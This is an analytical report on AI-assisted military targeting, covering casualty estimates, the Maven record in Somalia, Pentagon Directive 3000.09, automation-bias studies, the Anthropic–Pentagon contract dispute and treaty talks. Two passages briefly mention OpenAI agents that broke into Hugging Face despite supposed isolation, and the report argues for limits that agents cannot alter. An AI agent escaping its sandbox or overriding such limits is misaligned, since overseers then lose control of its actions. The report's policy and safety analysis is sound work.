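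A test like this would need about 430 different civilian sites per system to have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a system that wrongly marks 5 per cent of them from one that wrongly marks 10 per cent. Repeated runs on one site would not count as separate sites. Developers should not see the sites in advance, and testers would have to rerun the full test for each new version, since Claude's behaviour changed so much within a year. That would be hard to do within the 30 days in which Hegseth wants new commercial models to reach the military.

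No published test of language models as target selectors appears to combine the presence of the deploying country's own citizens or friendly forces, deliberately outdated intelligence, and a comparison with human analysts. Drinkall's games have none of the three, and the published accounts of the Vals study mention none. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, but the Pentagon has not released any results.

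## How likely large casualties are

Outsiders don't know how often AI-assisted targeting decisions are wrong without test results from the armed forces, so any estimate of the possible death toll has to combine past cases with assumed error rates. Useful thresholds for "large" casualties are 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. A single strike can cross one of these thresholds, and so can many small mistakes over a campaign.

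### Thresholds that past wars have crossed

Foreign civilian deaths in war have already crossed all three thresholds. An American drone killed ten people in Kabul in 2021, and the strike on the Minab school killed 156. By March 6, 2026, a week into the war with Iran, at least 1,332 Iranian civilians had died, according to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. That count probably includes people killed by Israeli strikes, and Minab accounts for about 12 per cent of it. Nobody has published how many died because a target was wrong and how many were bystanders at a real military site.

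Targeting mistakes have directly killed tens, and probably hundreds, of the attacking country's own citizens. Haaretz linked 20 hostage deaths to Israeli operations, and Iran's shootdown of flight 752 killed 176 people, most of them Iranian if dual nationals are counted. No known targeting mistake has directly killed thousands of the attacker's own people. Losses on that scale come from a wider war, which a mistake may help to start.

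Published warnings about military AI seldom estimate the probability of large casualties. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argued that even a proven low error rate would put thousands of civilian lives at risk, because AI can supply targets so quickly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned of "excessive civilian harm" from untested systems, according to Futurism. Lewis, writing in 2018 for CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, judged that the commonly feared problems with military AI posed a low real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire, though he thought other problems, such as operators' overconfidence, were serious. He was assessing systems that did one task, years before AI agents.

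None of these three is a forecast of the death toll, but arithmetic supports Viveros Álvarez's claim that thousands of lives could be at risk. If 0.5 per cent of targets are wrong and each wrong strike kills ten people on average, a campaign that strikes 20,000 targets would kill 1,000 people by mistake. At the average pace of the first 38 days in Iran, US forces would strike 20,000 targets in about two months.

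### Three calculations with assumed figures

All the error rates in these calculations are illustrative. Suppose that a headquarters approves 1,000 targets and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong targets is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. Although each target is 99.5 per cent likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent.

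An error rate of 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, is high but plausible. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and Minab is the best-documented mistake. If it was the only one, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. The rate could be even higher, because the public is unlikely to hear about a strike on a mislabelled building that was empty.

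The number of people killed by a strike on a wrong target depends largely on who is inside. If one wrong target in 50 is a crowded place where a strike kills more than 100 people, a campaign against 1,000 targets has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such strike. For 13,000 targets, the number officials gave for the first 38 days in Iran, the chance is 73 per cent. On these assumptions, a campaign that size would probably include a disaster like Minab.

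A country's own citizens are present at far fewer targets. Suppose that an air force carries out 10,000 strikes and that a citizen is at one target in every 1,000. Planners miss the citizen half the time, and half of the strikes in which they do so kill that person. The expected number of fatal strikes is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5

and the chance of at least one is about 92 per cent. The chance of ten or more is only about 0.03 per cent. A campaign like this would probably kill a citizen but would be very unlikely to kill tens of them, unless several were in the same building.

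This result depends heavily on how often citizens are present at targets, which is the hardest figure to know. If a citizen is at only one target in 10,000, the chance of at least one fatal strike falls to 22 per cent. If a citizen is at one target in 100, which is conceivable where the enemy holds many hostages, the expected number of fatal strikes rises to 25.

The third calculation uses the list of 1,000 targets again, but this time the errors have a common cause. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that a single fault, such as a corrupted database or a flawed model update, makes every target wrong, and otherwise every target is right. The expected number of wrong targets is still five, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

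| | Independent errors | One common-cause error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong targets | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no wrong target | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| Chance of 20 or more wrong targets | about 1 in 3 million | 0.5% |
| Deaths, at ten per wrong target | usually 10 to 100 | none or 10,000 |

A good safety record would be misleading in the common-cause case, because an air force that had completed a hundred such lists would still have a 61 per cent chance of never having seen the fault.

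Real systems fall between these extremes. If any two decisions on the list have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of wrong targets (roughly, how far it tends to stray from the average) is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where n is the number of targets and p the error rate. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.2. A correlation of only 0.01, too small for anyone to notice in a few dozen cases, raises it to 7.4. With a perfect correlation of 1, it is about 71. Testers who measure only the average error rate would miss this difference entirely.

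The assumption that all 1,000 strikes go ahead is pessimistic, since somebody would probably notice that something was wrong. The damage would depend largely on how soon they noticed. In six hours, US forces would strike about 250 targets at the pace of the first day in Iran, or about 85 at the campaign's average pace. Slower operations therefore limit the damage from a common-cause error, even if they don't prevent the error itself.

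Frequent software updates raise the risk further. If a new model arrived every month and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a fault like this, the chance of at least one such fault in five years would be 26 per cent. AI agents that communicate could also spread an error among themselves, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have done through their shared messages.

### Somalia before and after Maven

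The calculations assume an error rate, but AI may change that rate. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi looked for such a change in US strikes in Somalia, using the records of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Maven's image-recognition software reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

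| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

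Even the rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven to one in five, may be due to chance. Those shares amount to about 9 of the earlier strikes and about 31 of the later ones. With numbers this small, a gap at least this wide would appear about a quarter of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

The rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the Obama-era requirement of near certainty. According to The War Horse, Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said the old standard had required more evidence before a strike, including from informants, video and intercepted communications. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

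These looser rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so they cover the last third of the "before" period. Amnesty International linked the looser rules to a strike that killed three civilian men on November 12, 2017, before Maven arrived, according to The Intercept (2019). Comparing only those eight months with the two years after December 2017 would help separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, although eight months is a short period.

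The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 that the US military has confirmed or Airwars considers fairly well reported. The US military has admitted five deaths in that time. Shabibi's two periods include at least 104 deaths in only four years, so the comparison probably includes some weaker reports. Journalists may also have watched the campaign more closely as it grew, which would make the later records more complete.

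The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, which is a fair reading of the data. The data also do not show that it increased harm, although the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, may suggest that it did.

A case from Syria suggests how such software could add to civilian deaths even when it detects objects correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severely wounded a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, people misidentified the men in a vehicle that they might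 never have attacked if the software had not detected it.

Early versions of Maven also made many mistakes. Manson writes that they detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, because they were first trained on drone video recorded there.

Nobody can reliably extend the comparison to today's software. US Africa Command carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

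### The case that AI makes strikes more precise

People make many targeting mistakes without AI. In Afghanistan, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, according to CNA (2018). In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they thought the convoy was about to attack. Lewis therefore prefers to judge a machine by whether it would put civilians at less risk than a human soldier would, not by whether it is perfect. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed this test.

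Software might pass that test in a case like the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. The military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). A second camera covering the surrounding street, with software that only detected people, could have warned the crew without having to identify the aid worker.

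The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes AI systems designed to protect civilians. They combine many sensors to detect civilians entering an area. They also recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack when they find a risk. CNA (2022) found many other ways to use AI to protect civilians, some with techniques that already existed.

AI could also help armed forces learn from their mistakes. Lewis describes studies of several hundred incidents in Afghanistan. One finding was that drones were more likely than manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties there. Commanders changed their tactics in response to the studies. Assembling this evidence took analysts a long time, but software could search every new strike report for similar patterns and alert commanders within days.

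These arguments are strong for a single strike, but a campaign's death toll also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose that misidentification causes half of all incidents of civilian harm and that AI prevents half of those. Incidents per strike would fall by a quarter, but if the software also let the military carry out a third more strikes, the total number of incidents would not change. In Somalia, where strikes rose from 64 to 153, harm per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total from rising.

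The war with Iran suggests how much the number of strikes could grow. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it is accurate and that person worked twelve hours a day, each target received about five minutes of human work. Software might still make each decision more accurate, but it would have to make up for nearly all the checking that people no longer did.

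Political choices probably matter more than the software. Lawfare argues that recent targeting mistakes come from the Pentagon's decisions rather than from AI itself. It notes that the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm included instructions to use AI for that purpose, and that the department hired about 166 people to carry out the new policy. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations between 2007 and May 2025 linked civilian casualties to the rules for approving strikes.

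The best case for AI therefore requires commanders to use the time it saves to look for civilians, and to accept fewer strikes when the software finds them. Hegseth has instead made cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm and emphasised speed. US military use of AI in 2026 seems more likely to increase total civilian harm than to reduce it, even if it reduces the harm per strike. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because the military publishes little about its error rates.

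### Ranking the dangers to a country's own citizens

How likely each danger is depends on the war. The ranking below assumes 10,000 or more American strikes against a state that can hit back, with US troops nearby. It covers deaths whether or not AI was involved, because past cases rarely make it possible to separate the two. The scale is the number of deaths that one incident could plausibly cause or, for retaliation, a chain of incidents.

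| Danger to own citizens | Likelihood of at least one death | Possible scale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 1 (very likely) | 1 (thousands or more) | High |
| Friendly fire, apart from air defence | 2 (likely) | 5 (usually a few, at worst tens) | Moderate |
| Being near a target | 3 (about even) | 4 (tens) | Moderate |
| Air-defence mistakes | 4 (about one in three) | 3 (hundreds) | Moderate |
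| Code that spreads back | 5 (unlikely) | 2 (hundreds, possibly thousands) | Low |

Friendly fire ranks high for likelihood because it happens in most large wars. It caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. Each incident usually kills few people because troops spread out and can report a mistaken attack by radio, but one bomb on a crowded barracks could kill tens of people. AI could lower or raise this danger, depending on how current its data on friendly positions is.

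Whether citizens die near a target depends mainly on whether any are there. The illustrative calculation put the chance of such deaths between 22 and 92 per cent for 10,000 strikes, so "about even" is only a rough midpoint. For a country whose enemy holds hundreds of hostages, as Hamas did in 2023, this danger could be the most likely of all. Such deaths usually occur one or two at a time, but the total could reach the tens over a campaign or in a single strike on a building full of foreigners.

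The estimate of "about one in three" is based on three wars, which is a very small sample. American air defences killed one American pilot in 2003 and are not known to have killed any Americans in the 1991 Gulf War or the war with Iran. Mistaken shots are more common than deaths because crews often eject, as the aviators did in the Gettysburg and Kuwait incidents. Shooting down an airliner could kill hundreds of people, far more than died in these cases. Closing the airspace would remove most of that danger, whatever software the air defences used.

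Code that spreads back to its makers' country has probably caused the fewest deaths, though any it did cause would be hard to identify. Code that disabled 100 hospitals could cause a few hundred deaths, and a wider attack could cause more. This danger's place in the ranking is the least certain, because AI agents that can choose their own route through a network are new.

Retaliation ranks first on both measures. In 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia after a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from firing. In 2026, an Iranian drone killed six at Port Shuaiba. Retaliation by a nuclear-armed opponent could kill many times more. It is harder to estimate how much AI contributes to the danger than how large the danger is.

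A small chance of a much larger war can add more expected deaths among the attacker's own citizens than the strikes do. If a campaign has a 1 per cent chance of starting a conflict that kills 10,000 of those citizens, that adds 100 expected deaths. The 2.5 fatal strikes in the earlier calculation would add 2.5, assuming each killed one citizen. If AI raised the chance of such a conflict to 1.1 per cent, it would add ten expected deaths, four times as many as it could prevent by finding all the citizens those strikes would kill.

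## Rules that limit what an AI agent may decide

The number of people killed because of targeting errors depends partly on which decisions a government lets software make without a person. In the United States, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter issued it in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It mainly covers weapons that fire by themselves, so it leaves out much of what AI agents do.

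### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it need not mean manual control. A commander may therefore have exercised enough judgment by releasing a drone over an area to attack whatever matches its stored description of a missile launcher, even though nobody approves the particular target it hits.

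The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts to it. The tests must give confidence that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or request operator input. Its data sources must be open to audit, and operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must retest the system after changes. The directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves the Pentagon's research chief to set minimum reliability standards.

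Autonomous weapons then need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. This requirement matters for language models because Claude's behaviour in the Vals satellite test changed sharply between two versions less than a year apart. A new version could be a substantial change even if the supplier calls it an update.

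Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though the standards on judgment and testing still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks on them
- supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

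The second exemption covers systems like Patriot and Aegis when they defend a base or a ship, although these systems have the longest record of firing at their own side. It applies only if the target is equipment, not people, but the Patriot crews in 2003 believed they were firing at missiles. There is still good reason for the exemption, because a crew under missile attack can't go without a defence while officials in Washington deliberate.

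The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if the military need is urgent. Hegseth's monthly board can probably waive the senior review too.

Outsiders can't tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In a 2019 report, the Congressional Research Service said it knew of none that had gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and a Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual systems. The department has said little since then about how it applies the directive, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 rewrite of the directive had mostly clarified the procedure, with a flow chart and a working group, and had added no major new limits.

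### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and later in September Military Times still cited the 2023 text as the rule in force.

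A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger to American troops and allies, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgment. The memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It orders agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines control as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Given Hegseth's emphasis on speed, a looser directive seems more likely.

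The memorandum also cancelled a Biden-era memorandum and the guidance that came with it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. It had also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning, which is close to what happened with the report on the Chinese ship. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days but did not require it to keep either restriction.

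The military has changed its doctrine on how staffs choose targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, the version approved in April describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon has not published the document. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but this describes current practice rather than the future systems the doctrine discusses. The doctrine also warns staff against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary.

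Hegseth has also shortened reviews for defences against drones. A memo he signed on September 28 calls for legal reviews within 10 days and lets officials grant interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. After the deaths at Port Shuaiba, he understandably wants commanders to count delay as a risk. The memo also forbids one service from repeating another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, but a fault the first reviewers miss will probably reach every service.

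### An agent that recommends but does not fire

The agent in the earlier example tracks missile launchers through the night. It steers an unarmed drone, compares radar images, classifies the truck beside the farm as a launcher and ranks three aircraft that could bomb it. An officer reads the file and presses "approve", and a pilot drops the bomb.

The directive does not apply to unarmed drones or to systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon could reasonably conclude that it does not cover the agent. Pentagon lawyers could instead treat the agent and the aircraft as one semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition of such weapons includes functions that find and rank targets for an operator. The rules on testing and human judgment would then apply, but the senior review still would not, because a person makes the final selection.

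| System | Judgment and testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that picks its own truck | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised air defence of a base or ship | Yes | No |
| Missile fired at a target an officer chose | Yes | No |
| Agent that recommends targets | Only if it counts as part of a weapon | No |
| Agent that steers unarmed drones | No | No |
| Agent that attacks computer networks | No | No |

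If a changed setting let the agent order the strike itself, the system would need the approval of all those senior officials, even though it would find trucks with the same software and make the same mistakes as before. The directive closely regulates the order to strike, but the errors in cases like Minab occur much earlier in the process.

It also covers failure too narrowly for such cases. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), dealt with "unintended engagements" caused by failures such as software faults, jamming or human error. The database entry for Minab does not fit this description well, because the software may have worked as specified. A test that checks only for malfunctions would pass a system that attacks whatever an outdated record describes.

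CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but a broad version could require top officials to approve map software and weather forecasts. A narrower rule might cover only software that identifies a specific person or object as a possible target. It would include the launcher agent, Lavender and probably parts of Maven, but not tools that only display data. The Pentagon would object that reviews would slow every update. A lighter review for minor updates could partly address that objection, provided someone other than the supplier decides which updates are minor.

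### Experiments on automation bias

The directive assumes that people who can use their judgment will do so. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a similar assumption with students in a simulated cockpit. The students monitored gauges while doing other tasks. Some also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right.

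When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it responded to the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges, its users followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time. All the students had enough information to avoid both errors.

Suppose a list of targets contained five wrong ones. If reviewers caught 97 per cent of wrong targets, one would get through about every seven lists. If they caught 59 per cent, about two would get through on every list. These rates come from students watching gauges rather than targeting officers, so they only illustrate the possible size of the effect. But the students' error was of the same kind as the reported reliance on Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike.

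An experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, more closely resembled targeting. Volunteers briefly saw images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to say which group an unlabelled image belonged to and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answers. They did so in most cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, even though the researchers had shown them pictures of the damage done by drone strikes and urged them not to kill innocent people.

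Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Their 2024 study found that people who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. If the same is true of officers, a short course on AI could make them worse at reviewing its advice than no course would.

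The explanations that the directive asks for can also lead people to trust a system too much. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied people who searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers with help from a computer. After participants saw the computer make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, participants trusted and used it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

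These results don't justify removing the officer. People also reject good advice, and a reviewer who catches 59 per cent of errors is much better than none. In other studies by Skitka's group, people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy, but two-person crews made about as many errors as individuals, so a second signature may add little.

The directive would be stronger if it required the Pentagon to measure how much human judgment a system really allows, since the presence of an approval button doesn't show this. In an exercise, the Pentagon could mix 100 false targets into a realistic list and count how many of them the officers rejected at wartime speed. The number rejected, such as 59, would be the measure.

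### The September hearing in Congress

Witnesses made a similar point to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. More time alone would not help a reviewer who had only an outdated file, as at Minab.

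The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw that the man was panicking and told his soldiers to hold fire. The two men were brothers of a bridegroom, celebrating his wedding. An officer approving a strike from a headquarters would have had a correct report of a machine gun but could not have seen the man's face.

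Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the degree of autonomy gets too much attention. He would rather ask whether a system relies on statistical inference and how it fails in a particular place, because a small change in such a system's input can change its output substantially. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned against blaming AI for everything. He said AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images, and that if commanders decide to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within a limit that people set.

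### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract, as Anthropic did when it tried to ban the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A contract worth up to $200 million depended on whether the company would permit any lawful use rather than keep these bans. A senior official told Axios that negotiating individual uses with the company was impractical, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026).

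The Pentagon's final deadline passed at 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, the day before the war with Iran began. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers through which a foreign enemy might sabotage American systems. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks (The Decoder, *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*). The military still used Claude in the war, according to To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper relaying the Wall Street Journal. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

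The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If every supplier had its own forbidden uses, an officer could be unsure in the middle of a battle whether the software would work. Americans could also die if, for example, a model's restrictions stopped it from helping an air-defence crew during a drone attack. NSPM-11 therefore orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their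 products.

Anthropic's best argument is that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. A manufacturer that knows its product can't do a job safely has good reason not to sell it for that job, and Claude's results in the Vals study later supported Anthropic's judgment of its own models. "Any lawful use" also gives little protection where the law sets few limits. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can waive parts of its own directive. According to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued that current law leaves loopholes for surveillance, such as buying commercial data on Americans.

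The Pentagon is right that a company should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war. But Anthropic wanted to refuse a use in advance, in a contract that both sides could read, which gives the military time to find another supplier. Labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk went much further than ending the contract would have, and the company's refusal to accept new terms is weak evidence of any danger of sabotage.

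A federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic and called the blacklisting retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The federal appeals court in Washington seems to have sided with the Pentagon in a related case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court in October to reconsider a ruling that they said would "threaten all defense contractors". The courts are deciding whether the government may punish a supplier this way, not whether an AI model may select targets. As of November, Anthropic had not changed its public position on weapons.

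OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, but negotiated the right to build its own safeguards into the models and to place engineers alongside government staff. Its models are to run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. This limit keeps the models off a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre can still prepare the target list. Anthropic wanted human oversight of autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's principle is human "responsibility" for the use of force. The Decoder points out that someone can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired, even if no one intervened beforehand. Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he was writing about a competitor.

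The same is true of Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons. By every published account, people approved the targets on the first day of the war with Iran, so the restriction would not have prevented the strike on the school. The military could use Claude to help assess intelligence and identify targets without breaking the company's terms. Like the directive, the contract dispute was mostly about whether a person or a machine makes the final decision to strike.

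### What Congress has required

American statutes on military autonomy mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to the same committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither law limits what an agent may recommend or decide.

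The defence authorisation bill for 2027 is mainly about organisation. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would create a robotic warfare command similar to the one Hegseth wants, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational tests. Its staff would know the weapons best, but they would also be judging the systems they most wanted to use. Only the Senate's version included this provision. A president can set up a combatant command without new legislation, but special powers over budgets and purchases may need it.

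### The Geneva talks of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21.

Under an agreement reached at a UN conference, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group had already agreed on elements of a possible text before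 the conference, so the experts have earlier work to build on.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, diplomats told reporters, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). Ukraine, which uses drones with growing autonomy against Russia, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026). In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning only weapons with features such as full autonomy and no way for a person to stop them, which would leave most real systems legal.

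Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one country can block a treaty that the other 127 want. Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest preparing for negotiations outside it. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions won treaties this way in 1997 and 2008, but the United States and Russia never joined either one. The states most able to build AI targeting agents would probably stay out of a new treaty too. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, which shows broad political support but is not binding.

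A binding protocol would have the same gap as the American directive if it covered only weapons that select and attack targets without a person. It would not cover the agent that prepared the launcher file. The ordinary law of war would still apply, as it did in the UN mission's findings on Minab.

### Technical limits on an agent

Engineers can build some limits into the system around an agent so that it can't exceed them, whatever it concludes about a target. These limits are useful whether the agent fires or only recommends. They have to run in separate software that the agent can't change, because it may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Even these separate barriers need testing, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

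| Limit | Friendly fire | Citizens near a target | Air-defence mistakes | Code that spreads back | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic bounds | Strong if troops stay out of the area | Weak | Moderate, through safe corridors | Moderate, as a list of permitted networks | Weak |
| Time limits | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| No-strike lists | Moderate if positions are current | Strong for known places only | Moderate for identified flights | Weak | Weak |
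| Abort links | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate while contact lasts | None |

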